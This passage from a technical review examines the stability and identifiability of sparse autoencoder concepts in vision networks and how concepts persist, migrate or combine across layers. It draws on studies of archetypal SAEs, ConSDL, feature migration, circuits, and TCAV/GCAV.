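In the first case, two concepts stay the same and two disappear. In the second, every concept has rotated by 60 degrees, so none is the same. Someone whose explanation relied on one of these concepts would have an even chance of finding that concept again in the first case and no chance in the second.

The DINOv2 dictionaries don't fit the second case exactly, because the best-matched pair of TopK atoms had a cosine of 0.993. But some important concepts had only intermediate matches. The second most important concept for rabbits in one run had a cosine of 0.58 with its closest match in another run.

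Results from language models give some support to the first case. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it matched the same counterpart by both encoder and decoder direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The similarities formed a high peak and a low one, with fewer values between. If the DINOv2 similarities also had two narrow peaks, say at 0.95 and at the chance level of 0.12, a mean of 0.542 would imply that about half the concepts had survived.

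Choi and colleagues checked this more directly in a vision model by training plain SAEs with 12,288 atoms on CLIP. The average similarity between seeds was 0.525, and only about 4,000 atoms, or a third, had an average cosine above 0.7 with their counterparts in the other runs. The estimate that half survive was therefore too high for these SAEs, at least at that threshold. A stability score is much easier to interpret when it is reported with the share of concepts above a stated cosine.

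Paulo and Belrose had a language model write and score explanations of the features. They found that shared features were easier to explain on average, but many orphan features, those without a close counterpart, also had good explanations. When they compared nine seeds instead of two, about 35 per cent of features still occurred in only one run. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable concepts.

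### Three scores for the same kind of SAE

The stability measured on DINOv2 varies between experiments and can be higher than 0.542. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and measured a stability of 0.836. Choi and colleagues measured an average of 0.73 over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

One likely reason is the number of active concepts. In the DINOv2 experiment of Fel and colleagues, about 200 of 2,000 concepts were active on each patch, while Nelson and colleagues allowed 40 of 4,096. In language models, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell when they allowed more active features or enlarged the dictionary. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, raised the number of active features in GPT-2 from 32 to 80, the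 share of features that returned in at least 95 per cent of runs fell from 62 to 50 per cent.

The training recipe may matter as much. Nelson and colleagues scaled every activation to length 1, started the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and added a loss term to keep concepts from becoming inactive. They say stability depended heavily on such choices. The two DINOv2 experiments differ in recipe, sparsity and dictionary size, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the difference between 0.542 and 0.836.

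Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As the number of tokens increased, the share of features that almost never returned fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### Stability and near-duplicates

In the DINOv2 table, the more stable dictionaries almost always have higher coherence. The three most stable all have a coherence above 0.97, so each contains at least one pair of nearly identical atoms. Their lower effective ranks also suggest less diversity, although Fel and colleagues count them as a strength. The archetypal SAE avoids the trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it may still face one between stability and diversity.

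Duplicate atoms can raise stability. In an extreme case, all 2,000 atoms in a dictionary are copies of the average activation. Every run returns the same dictionary, so its stability is 1, even though it contains only one concept. In a less extreme case, an atom with five near copies in the other run has five chances of a good match. A component shared by all atoms also raises every cosine similarity, including those between unrelated concepts.

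Choi and colleagues measured how much duplicate atoms raise the stability score of their method, ConSDL, on CLIP. Without ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms, a dictionary of 12,288 atoms had about 5,600 duplicates and a stability of 0.85. With the penalty, it had about one duplicate and a stability of 0.78. They then removed duplicates from the first dictionary, counting atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.6 as copies. This removed 41 per cent of the atoms and also lowered stability to 0.78, so duplicates had added about 0.07 to the score.

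No comparable figure exists for archetypal SAEs, and their coherence of 0.973 doesn't measure how many near copies there are. Their effective rank is 310, against 372 for the TopK SAE, which suggests a moderate loss of variety. Choi and colleagues wanted to include archetypal SAEs in their comparison but couldn't find settings that made training stable enough.

### Building concepts from real activations

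An archetypal SAE makes every atom a weighted average of real activations, whereas an ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space, including in directions where no activation points. The name comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. Fel and colleagues implement the archetypal SAE in four steps.

1. They run k-means on the activations and keep 32,000 cluster centres, which form the rows of a matrix C. Using all the activations, of which there are hundreds of millions, would be too expensive.
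2. They define the dictionary as D = WC. Each row of W contains one atom's weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. An atom with a weight of 0.5 on a cluster of rabbit ears and 0.5 on a cluster of hare ears lies halfway between the two centres.
3. They train W and the encoder while C stays fixed. At each step they set negative weights to zero and divide every row by its sum, so that the constraint continues to hold.
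4. In the relaxed version, they add a small correction Λ, so that D = WC + Λ. A limit δ on the size of Λ keeps the atoms near the averages. The cluster centres don't reach the outermost activations, and the correction makes up for this.

The constraint keeps atoms closer to real activations. The average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest real activation was 0.94 in the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 0.45 in the TopK dictionary.

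Why this should make the dictionary stable is less clear. Fel and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be when the data change by at most ε:

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

The second term doesn't shrink when the data stay the same, so with ε = 0 the bound is still 2√k‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the size of the entire activation matrix. Any two dictionaries that meet the constraint are at most this far apart. The bound is therefore correct but uninformative, and the evidence for stability comes only from the experiments.

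The dictionary's starting point may explain part of the experimental result. In the published pseudocode, W starts with a single 1 in each row, which places the first atom exactly on the first cluster centre, the second on the second, and so on. If all runs use the same centres, they all start from the same dictionary, and the seed affects only the encoder and the order of the images. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem in a study that matched SAE features between adjacent layers of the language model Gemma 2, where all the SAEs had started from the same seed. A stricter test of archetypal SAEs would recompute the clusters for every run or start W from random weights.

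### Tests with known answers

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, so Fel and colleagues added two tests in which they knew some of the right answers. One is the collage test described earlier, in which a method has to find a concept for each object in a set. They used an image generator to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, sweets and cocktails, and assembled 4,000 collages from each set, half for training and half for testing.

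Archetypal SAEs averaged between 95 and 96 per cent accuracy on all four networks, while TopK SAEs averaged between 81 and 83 per cent. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was more accurate on all twelve sets, by 5 percentage points for cocktails and 19 for landscapes.

The same test shows that stability doesn't guarantee correct concepts. Convex NMF was the most stable method in the seed experiment, and its atoms, like the archetypal SAE's, are weighted averages of activations. Yet it scored 76 per cent on the DINOv2 collages, the lowest of all twelve methods. Semi-NMF, about as stable as the archetypal SAE, scored 83 per cent, close to the TopK SAE's 81. Stability alone therefore can't explain the archetypal SAE's performance on this test.

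The other test uses the network's own classifier. For each class, the final layer of an image classifier has a direction vᵢ, and the class's score rises as the activation points further that way. The test finds the atom closest to each class direction and averages over the c classes:

plausibility = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ (vᵢ · Dⱼ)

On a ResNet-50, TopK SAEs scored between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on dictionary size, and archetypal SAEs scored about 0.6. On ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, the TopK score stayed near 0.17 regardless of dictionary size. The most relaxed archetypal SAE scored only 0.12 with a dictionary of 512 atoms, but 0.56 with 32,000.

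This test probably favours archetypal SAEs. Training a classifier pushes the activations of each class towards that class's direction, so averages of activations should lie close to it. The score is also higher for dictionaries with concepts for whole classes, so a dictionary with excellent concepts for ears, paws and fur could score low if none of them pointed towards "rabbit".

### Identifiable dictionaries and identifiable codes

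Stability as defined above compares only dictionaries, but an explanation of a particular image also depends on the codes, which determine the concepts it reports as present. Nelson and colleagues therefore call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the concepts. This definition doesn't require knowing the true concepts. It is a minimum standard, because two runs that give different accounts of how a network works can't both be right.

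*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the problem into two questions: whether the data determine the dictionary, and whether a known dictionary determines the codes. The answer to the second can be no even in two dimensions. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.71, 0.71)

The activation (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + 1.41c. Both descriptions use two active concepts and reconstruct the activation equally well. If a stands for wheels, b for logos and c for a wheel with a logo on it, two runs could learn the same three atoms, yet the concept "logo" could be active for this image in one run and inactive in the other.

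A condition called the restricted isometry property excludes such cases. For some δ below 1, it requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most 2K non-zero entries, where K is the number of concepts allowed on one input. The difference between two codes with K active concepts each has at most 2K non-zero entries. If the condition holds, a difference other than zero can't produce a zero change in the activation, so two different codes can't describe the same activation. In the example, the difference between the codes is (1, 1, −1.41), which D maps to zero, so the condition fails.

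Near-duplicate atoms come close to failing the condition in the same way. The relaxed archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 has a pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.973. If one unit of the first atom is replaced with one unit of the second, the squared length of the change is 2 in the code but only 2 − 2 × 0.973 = 0.054 in the activation. Two runs could easily use different atoms from the pair, though this matters only if both atoms could encode the same images. A large dictionary has too many possible combinations of concepts to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition that applies only to combinations that occur in the data.

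They also prove that, for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different concepts on some inputs. The proof doesn't show that every SAE has such a dictionary, but their measurements suggest that real SAEs have some of this problem. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the dictionaries had a similarity of 0.836, but the sets of concepts active on a patch overlapped by only 0.519 (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). With 40 active concepts in each run, that means about 27 were shared.

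To improve this, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative codes, so that one atom can represent both a pattern and its opposite, and added a penalty that pushes atoms used together towards being perpendicular. The overlap rose to 0.585, or about 30 of 40 concepts. They then switched to a more powerful encoder that refines the codes in five steps. The resulting model had the lowest reconstruction error of all their models on DINOv2, but the overlap dropped to 0.356, or about 21 of 40.

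### Features that vary inside subspaces that return

A repeated extraction that doesn't recover a direction may still recover the region of activation space around it. Gerasimov and colleagues studied this in June 2026 in three families of language models (GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma-2), but not in vision networks.

In the main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Setting a group of stable features to zero damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than zeroing four times as many unstable ones.

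The unstable features were concentrated in part of the activation space. Their effective rank was 59 to 65 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable features, and the subspace they spanned in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs. This evidence is limited because a subspace that fills 60 per cent of all dimensions will capture about 60 per cent of any random set of directions. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier that learned to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run and did so almost as well in other runs. Its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

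Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, of which 80 were unrelated and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated directions almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well. This mechanism could explain unstable features in real models, though they do not claim that it explains all of them.

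Many of the unstable features in language models respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, which have no obvious visual equivalent. But the geometric argument doesn't depend on language. If a network represents the poses of a dog's head by a plane of directions, two dictionaries may divide that plane differently and score badly on stability. Vielhaben and colleagues treat a whole subspace as one concept, so by their definition both dictionaries would have found the same concept.

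Checking stability can also reveal features that look interpretable but are meaningless. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically written explanations of the features could still score well.

### Solving for each activation separately

ConSDL, which Choi and colleagues published in October 2026, is based on the idea that the encoder causes much of the instability. An SAE's encoder has to estimate the codes in a single step. Each dictionary update relies on these estimates, so if they are poor, runs with different seeds can learn different dictionaries.

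Choi and colleagues tested the first part of this idea on artificial activations with known codes. They kept the dictionary of a trained TopK SAE fixed and replaced the encoder's codes with ones optimised for each activation. This raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.86 to 0.95. For a dictionary that had failed to learn the true directions, the correlation stayed at 0.02, so optimising the codes after training can't make up for a bad dictionary.

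ConSDL therefore removes the encoder and alternates between codes and dictionary throughout training. For each activation x, it first looks for the non-negative codes z that minimise

½‖x − zD − b‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

where b is a constant offset and λ controls sparsity. The search takes about 30 rounds. Each round adjusts the codes to reduce the error, subtracts a small amount from all of them and sets any negative ones to zero. The λ term also makes the remaining codes too small, so a second step keeps the selected concepts and recalculates their amounts without it. The last step holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary, with the penalty on similar atoms that are active together.

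Averaged over three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, ConSDL's stability was 0.78 on CLIP and 0.84 on DINOv2, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for TopK SAEs. It beat the best of the six competing methods by only 4.8 and 1.6 per cent. The codes improved more, and on DINOv2 the activity of matched concepts correlated at 0.78 between runs on average, against 0.69 for TopK. MP-SAE, which selects concepts one at a time, had dictionaries nearly as stable as ConSDL's across two vision and two language models (0.82 against 0.84), but its codes correlated at only 0.49.

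In the largest CLIP dictionaries, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 atoms had an average cosine above 0.7 with their counterparts in other runs, more than twice as many as in a plain SAE. One of these ConSDL atoms responded to animals of any species in close contact, such as nuzzling or huddling. Its counterparts in the other two runs had cosines of 0.75 and 0.79 and responded to the same kind of scene. Choi and colleagues found the same ranking of methods on these dictionaries when they matched concepts by their activity on 50,000 images instead of by direction.

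On the artificial data, across seven methods and sixteen settings, stability (agreement between runs) had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. This supports using stability to judge correctness when the true concepts are unknown, but only for methods of this type and for activations that are sparse sums of directions. Convex NMF's result on the collages shows that a strongly constrained method can be stable without finding the right concepts.

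In the largest CLIP setting, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per patch to train as a TopK SAE, and 23 times as long to compute the codes afterwards. Its concepts were also not always more useful. When Choi and colleagues used the five best atoms to recognise each image category, ConSDL did slightly worse than TopK on DINOv2 and slightly better on CLIP.

ConSDL's concepts also change with dictionary size. On CLIP, one atom for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 atoms corresponded to six atoms in a dictionary of 12,288, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Across the four models, between 45 and 55 per cent of the consistent atoms in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, so a concept that recurs with every seed can still depend on dictionary size. In plain and TopK SAEs, the retriever concept was nearly identical at both sizes, with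 cosines of 0.99 and 0.98.

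## Comparisons between layers of one network

Suppose an extraction finds a wheel concept in layer 8 of a network and another in layer 9. We can test whether the two are related in several ways. In a reading test, we apply the layer 8 direction to the layer 9 activations and see whether it still picks out wheels. In a rediscovery test, we extract concepts from layer 9 separately and look for one that is active on the same images. In a composition test, we change the layer 8 concept and see whether the layer 9 concept changes with it. A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another.

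If the network rotates the wheel direction between layers 8 and 9, reading fails but rediscovery can succeed. If the direction survives but makes up only a small part of layer 9's activations, reading can succeed while an SAE with few active concepts per image leaves the direction out. A layer 9 concept for a wheel on a road may depend heavily on the layer 8 wheel concept without being the same concept.

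### Why a ViT should keep its concepts

Each layer of a ViT adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + uₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the activation that enters layer l, and uₗ is the update that the layer computes. Researchers call this shortcut a residual connection, and they call the running total x the residual stream. If layer 3 adds a direction that represents wheels to the total, the direction stays until a later layer subtracts it. All layers share the same axes, so researchers can compare directions from two layers by their cosine.

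Older CNNs such as VGG16 have no residual connections, while ResNets have them but change the number of dimensions several times across their layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared whole layers and found that the lower and higher layers of a ViT resemble each other more than those of a CNN. Residual connections affected both this resemblance and performance more in ViTs than in ResNets.

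A concept can persist through the layers while making up a smaller share of the activation. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) quotes an argument that Yun and colleagues made about the language model BERT, that an important early feature is "carried all the way to the end with gradually decayed weight". As an illustration, if twelve layers each add an update of the same length, all perpendicular to one another, the first update has a cosine of 1/√12, or about 0.29, with the final sum. The concept added by the first layer is still there in full, but the activation now also contains the eleven later updates.

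### Following concepts through training

Järve and colleagues studied both layers and stages of training. They trained a ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers and 192 dimensions, to classify ImageNet photographs for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, and it reached 72.6 per cent accuracy. They then trained a separate SAE with 960 atoms for each layer at each saved checkpoint. The SAEs took as input only the CLS token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image for the classifier.

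To follow concept k from one combination of layer and checkpoint, A, to another, B, they calculated two scores on the same images:

fixed score = ρ(activity of k in A, activity of k when A's SAE runs on B)

independent score = maxⱼ ρ(activity of k in A, activity of concept j in B's own SAE)

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two concepts rank the images. The fixed score tests reading and the independent score tests rediscovery. A concept can be present and still get a low fixed score if the network has rotated or split it, or a low independent score if B's SAE happened not to learn it. Järve and colleagues therefore used the larger score as the final one.

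The result for each concept is a map of scores by layer and epoch. To locate the concept on this map, the analysis discards every score below half of the best score found outside the concept's starting point. It then calculates a centre for each epoch, which is the average of the remaining layer numbers weighted by exp(score). Feature migration means that this centre shifts by more than one layer between the start and end of the concept's active life. Concepts spread over many layers are not counted.

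Concepts rarely moved to deeper layers. At most 4 per cent of those from any one starting point did so, mostly at early checkpoints. Movement to earlier layers was more common, again mainly early in training, and the average drift was about 2.5 layers where it was strongest. For example, concepts from the first epoch mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3. This would make sense if the network at first needs many layers to compute a concept and later learns to compute it in fewer.

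Deep layers settled first. Early layers became more stable as training went on, but never as stable as the deep ones. Concepts in the early layers still tended to last a long time, which fits the argument that, with residual connections, a concept can stay in the network for most of training while the layer where it is easiest to detect keeps changing.

In a second network, trained on ten broad ImageNet categories, drift was also mostly towards earlier layers. But it affected concepts from later layers most, whereas in the first network it had affected those from early layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of drift than for which layers it affects.

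### How far to trust the drift

Taking the larger of two scores can only raise the result, and the independent score is already the best of up to 960 candidates. A final score of 0.6 could mean either that the old direction still works or that a new SAE found something similar. Separate maps for the two scores would distinguish these cases. A shuffled baseline that repeats both maximum steps would show how much of the score is due to chance.

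The cut-off matters more for migration. It depends on each concept's own best score, so a concept that matches nothing else well still gets a path through the network. If its best score elsewhere is 0.1, every layer that scores above 0.05 counts towards its centre. The weights do little to correct this, since a layer with a score of 0.9 gets only 1.5 times the weight of a layer with 0.5. Some of the apparent migration could come from weak matches that pass the cut-off at one checkpoint and miss it at the next.

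The SAEs may also have biased the results towards the main finding. Their reconstruction errors were higher in deeper layers and later in training. If they also rediscovered fewer concepts in those cases, scores in the deep layers would fall over time and the centres would appear to move towards the input. The fixed score doesn't depend on the new SAE and should limit this effect, but the combined score doesn't show by how much.

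Järve and colleagues trained one small supervised network per dataset and did not retrain the SAEs with other seeds, although dictionaries from the same layer can differ considerably between seeds. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces this noise but doesn't show whether a second ViT would drift in the same way. The SAEs and maps for ImageNet alone took about 192 hours on one GPU, and Järve and colleagues say stronger claims would need several seeds.

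Using the CLS token may affect the results for early layers most. This token starts out the same for every image and gains information only as attention copies it from the patches. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the CLS token at every layer of a large DINOv2 model and found that the token contained no information in the early layers. If something similar is true of ViT-Tiny, the instability of its early layers may be weak evidence about the patches, where colours and edges would be represented.

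### What SAEs find at each depth

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the broadest survey across layers so far, and it includes the image patches. It trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of three ViTs: a supervised classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers inspected 200 concepts per layer by eye, about 6,600 in all, and sorted them into categories such as colour, line, texture and object.

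All three networks progressed from colours and lines in the early layers to objects and their parts in the later ones. Many early concepts were tied to single patches. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fitted within a patch. By layer 5, one concept responded to the foreheads of various animals. Other concepts represented position, responding to certain rows, columns or patches in early layers and to vaguer regions in deeper ones.

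In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people without experience in the field both rated SAE concepts in every layer as more interpretable than neurons. Ratings were lower in the middle layers than at either end. Some middle-layer concepts, such as the narrow space between two objects, were hard to put into words, so a count of nameable concepts will tend to understate diversity in those layers.

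Olson and colleagues tested for broader categories. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy called WordNet, in which a corgi is a kind of dog and a dog a kind of animal. For each SAE concept, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains every class for which the concept is active. Then they calculated

coverage = classes for which the concept is active / all ImageNet classes in that category

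A concept that is active for three of a category's four classes scores 0.75. If it is also active for teapots, the smallest category that contains all of its classes becomes very large, so the score drops to nearly zero.

At layer 24 of the 40-layer DINOv2, most concepts were active either for a single class or for many unrelated ones. Layer 36 had 90 concepts that each covered several classes and exactly matched a category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. Over all layers, 479 of the 491,520 atoms, or about one in a thousand, had a coverage above 0.99, compared with only 6 random directions. The measure probably misses many good concepts, since one stray class can disqualify a concept.

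Dictionary size also affects how specific the concepts in a layer look. In the main experiment of Järve and colleagues, label entropy was high in the later layers, so concepts there were spread over many classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had found the opposite trend in a DenseNet, and Järve and colleagues also found it in the network trained on ten categories. Järve and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of atoms available, since 960 atoms can't include one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ten categories leave plenty of room. The number of atoms per class can therefore reverse the result of a comparison of diversity between layers.

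### Linking concepts across layers

Surveys by depth show which kinds of concept each layer has, but not how concepts in different layers depend on one another. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) was an early attempt to map these dependencies automatically in both CNNs and transformers. A connectome is a graph for one class, whose nodes are the concepts in each layer and whose edges are their influence on concepts in later layers. Each connectome is built from 50 images in three steps.

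1. They divide each image into segments by clustering the activations of the last layer. They then divide each segment further with the activations of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer.
2. They run every segment through the network separately and group the segments of each layer with k-means. The centre of each group is a concept.
3. They train a linear classifier to separate an earlier concept's segments from random images, which gives a direction for that concept. For each segment of a later concept, they calculate whether a small step in this direction, at the earlier layer, would bring the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the edge is the share of segments for which it would.

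A direction with no influence should score about 0.5, so they compare each weight with those from 20 sets of random images and remove edges whose weights don't differ significantly. The printed formula counts the segments for which the distance grows, but the text makes clear that they mean those for which it shrinks.

In a connectome for tow trucks in VGG16, wheel and asphalt concepts in the eighth layer both connect to a ninth-layer concept for a wheel on the road. Kowal and colleagues checked such links by averaging the edge weights over all the paths from each concept to the class. Concepts with higher averages tended to produce a higher class score when the network was given only their segments. This supports the weights as a whole, but not any particular edge. An edge can also be strong because the network passes a concept on nearly unchanged, so the weight from a wheel concept to a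 nearly identical one in the next layer could be as high as the weight to a new concept.

They compared three CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG16 and MobileNetV3) with two transformers (a ViT and MViT), using four layers of each and 50 classes. All five had many weakly connected concepts in the early layers and a few strongly connected ones at the end. The number of connections per concept fell steadily with depth in the CNNs, but stayed about the same in the transformers until the last layer. In that layer, the strength of the connections varied more in the transformers, so some concepts contributed much more than others. For the tow truck class, more than half of ResNet-50's late concepts were about the background, while only one of MViT's was.

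Every network ended with about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background. The method may contribute to this result. In the four networks for which Kowal and colleagues list sizes by layer, the average segment in the last layer covered about half of the image, so about two fit in each image. Earlier layers get more and smaller segments because the method repeatedly divides the segments from later layers. This can't fully explain how the number of concepts varies, because in graphs of all layers it peaked at about 20, some 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, rather than in the first layer.

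Training can matter as much as architecture. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the edges to the class had an average weight of 0.92, so nearly every concept in the late layers raised the class score, including those for the background. In a ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions, the average was 0.63. Someone comparing one CNN with one transformer could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of architecture.

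### Persistence and composition in a ViT circuit

The residual replacement model, from the survey of 6,600 concepts, replaces the activations of each layer with SAE concepts plus the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For a given image, it estimates the importance of the link from concept u to concept d in the next layer as

I(u → d) = (effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

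where u′ is the median activity of u over the dataset and the two effects are gradients. Starting from the class, the method keeps the most important concepts in the last layer, then those in the layer before that are most important to them, and so on. The result is called a circuit.

In a circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the first layers mainly contain concepts for green. Round shapes appear at layer 6 and round fruit at layer 8. A concept active only for Granny Smiths appears at layer 9 and remains until the end. This example contains both persistence and composition, which the researchers tried to tell apart by comparing directions. For each concept in the circuit, the concept in the next layer with the most similar direction was also in the circuit. In all but three pairs of adjacent layers, the strongest links also led to the concepts with the most similar directions,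 as expected if the residual stream passes them on.

Two concepts in layer 3 may combine to form a new one in layer 4. They have cosines of 0.44 and 0.48 with the new concept, and their sum has a cosine of 0.62. This is weak evidence for composition, because the sum of two nearly perpendicular directions with such cosines is always closer to the target than either direction alone. Another single concept in layer 3 was also closer to the new concept than the sum was, with a cosine of 0.68. The gradients are better evidence because they directly estimate the influence of one concept on another.

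Across 1,500 images and circuits of different sizes, the circuits accounted for an average of 94 per cent of the supervised ViT's class score, compared with 30 per cent for randomly chosen concepts. The evidence for the links inside the circuits is weaker. Removing a circuit's concepts in one layer reduced the activity of its later concepts by an average of 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for random circuits. Much of the reduction therefore comes from disturbing the network at all, and the rest from the particular links.

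In one circuit, contrast concepts lead to lines, lines to curves, and simple curves to more complex ones, much like a sequence earlier researchers found in the CNN InceptionV1. Applying the circuit method to trains showed that a graffiti concept fed into the freight car concept. The researchers removed one misleading concept of this kind for each of seven classes. The score for distinguishing real members of a class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

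### One dictionary for several layers

If a concept such as a wheel persists through five layers, five separate SAEs may each learn their own version of it. It then counts as five concepts, which makes the network look more diverse than it is. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes this duplication and a way to avoid it, the cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, concepts from earlier layers can also contribute to the prediction, so later layers don't need their own copies.

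*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested cross-layer transcoders on a ViT. Each concept has a separate output direction for every later layer it affects, so its contribution to each layer can be read directly. The network's classifications stayed close to normal when the transcoders replaced only a late part of it, but quality dropped when they replaced all layers for all tokens. Ordinary transcoders, with one dictionary per layer, did about equally well in both cases. Sharing concepts across layers therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the explanation is least reliable for the early processing of patches.

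A crosscoder uses one set of codes for several layers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it rebuilds each layer from these shared codes, using directions specific to that layer. Researchers can then see which concepts keep their direction and which ones later layers modify. But the design assumes that a concept has the same activity in every layer. If the network's wheel concept responds to all round objects in layer 4 and only to wheels in layer 9, the crosscoder has to fit both layers imperfectly with one atom or use two.

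### Why scores for a named concept change with the layer

A user can test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras without extracting concepts, by using a concept activation vector, the direction that separates pictures of stripes from random pictures. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra images for which a small step along this vector, at a chosen layer, raises the network's output for zebra. The edge weights in a connectome are this score adapted to pairs of layers.

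The choice of layer can change which concepts seem to matter for a class. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, calculated TCAV scores at many layers of the CNN GoogLeNet. For zebras, stripes had an average score of 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.19 across layers, and dots had 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.22. In one layer, all the concepts they tested scored high for zebras, so someone who used only that layer might have concluded that dots matter too.

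One reason is that the vector may not point along the concept. A classifier finds the direction that best separates two groups of images. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes plus brightness and another only to brightness. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the stripes, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first neuron, which moves the activation along (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) measured this error with pairs of images that differed only in whether they contained the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, vectors that estimate how activations change with the concept were closer to the true direction than the classifier's. Distracting signals such as brightness differ from layer to layer, so the size of the error probably does too.

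Better vectors would not entirely remove contradictions between layers' scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that adding the vector for stripes at one layer does not have the same effect on a later layer as adding the later layer's own vector for stripes, even when the vectors are optimised to agree as closely as possible. This is expected when a layer sets negative values to zero. If a neuron is at 1, adding 0.5 raises its output by 0.5, but if it is at −1, adding 0.5 changes nothing. No single vector added at the later layer can match both effects. The paper suggests that vectors from different layers represent different components of a concept, in which case contradictory scores can both be right.

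### Does fusion find a common concept or impose one?

He and colleagues see the variation between layers as a fault and try to remove it with GCAV, which combines a concept's vectors from all layers into one. These vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so a separate autoencoder for each layer first compresses them to the same number. The method then trains a network to place the vectors for one concept close together and away from vectors trained on random images. Finally, an attention network fuses them into a global vector, which the autoencoders' decoders convert back into a direction for each layer.

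After fusion, the TCAV scores varied much less across layers. For zebras in GoogLeNet, their standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.042 for stripes and from 0.218 to 0.019 for dots. But the fusion step is trained to minimise this variation, since its loss combines the variance of the TCAV scores across layers with a penalty for moving away from the individual layers' vectors. A low variance therefore shows that the training worked, and could occur even if the layers had no concept in common.

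The tests with other settings are more informative. These are the results for stripes and zebras in GoogLeNet:

| Version | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 3:1 over consistency | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GCAV, weighted 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| GCAV, weighted 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| GCAV without the alignment step | 0.844 | 0.134 |
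| GCAV without the fusion step | 0.672 | 0.220 |

If the layers shared a concept hidden by noise, combining their vectors should bring their scores closer together even under weak pressure to agree. With equal weights, though, the scores stay almost as spread out as at the start, and aligning the vectors without fusing them spreads the scores slightly more. Only strong pressure on the variance itself makes the scores agree. When He and colleagues removed the consistency penalties, the scores fell to about 0.5 in every layer, roughly what a meaningless direction would get, so it is easy to make scores agree across layers with a vector that has lost the concept.

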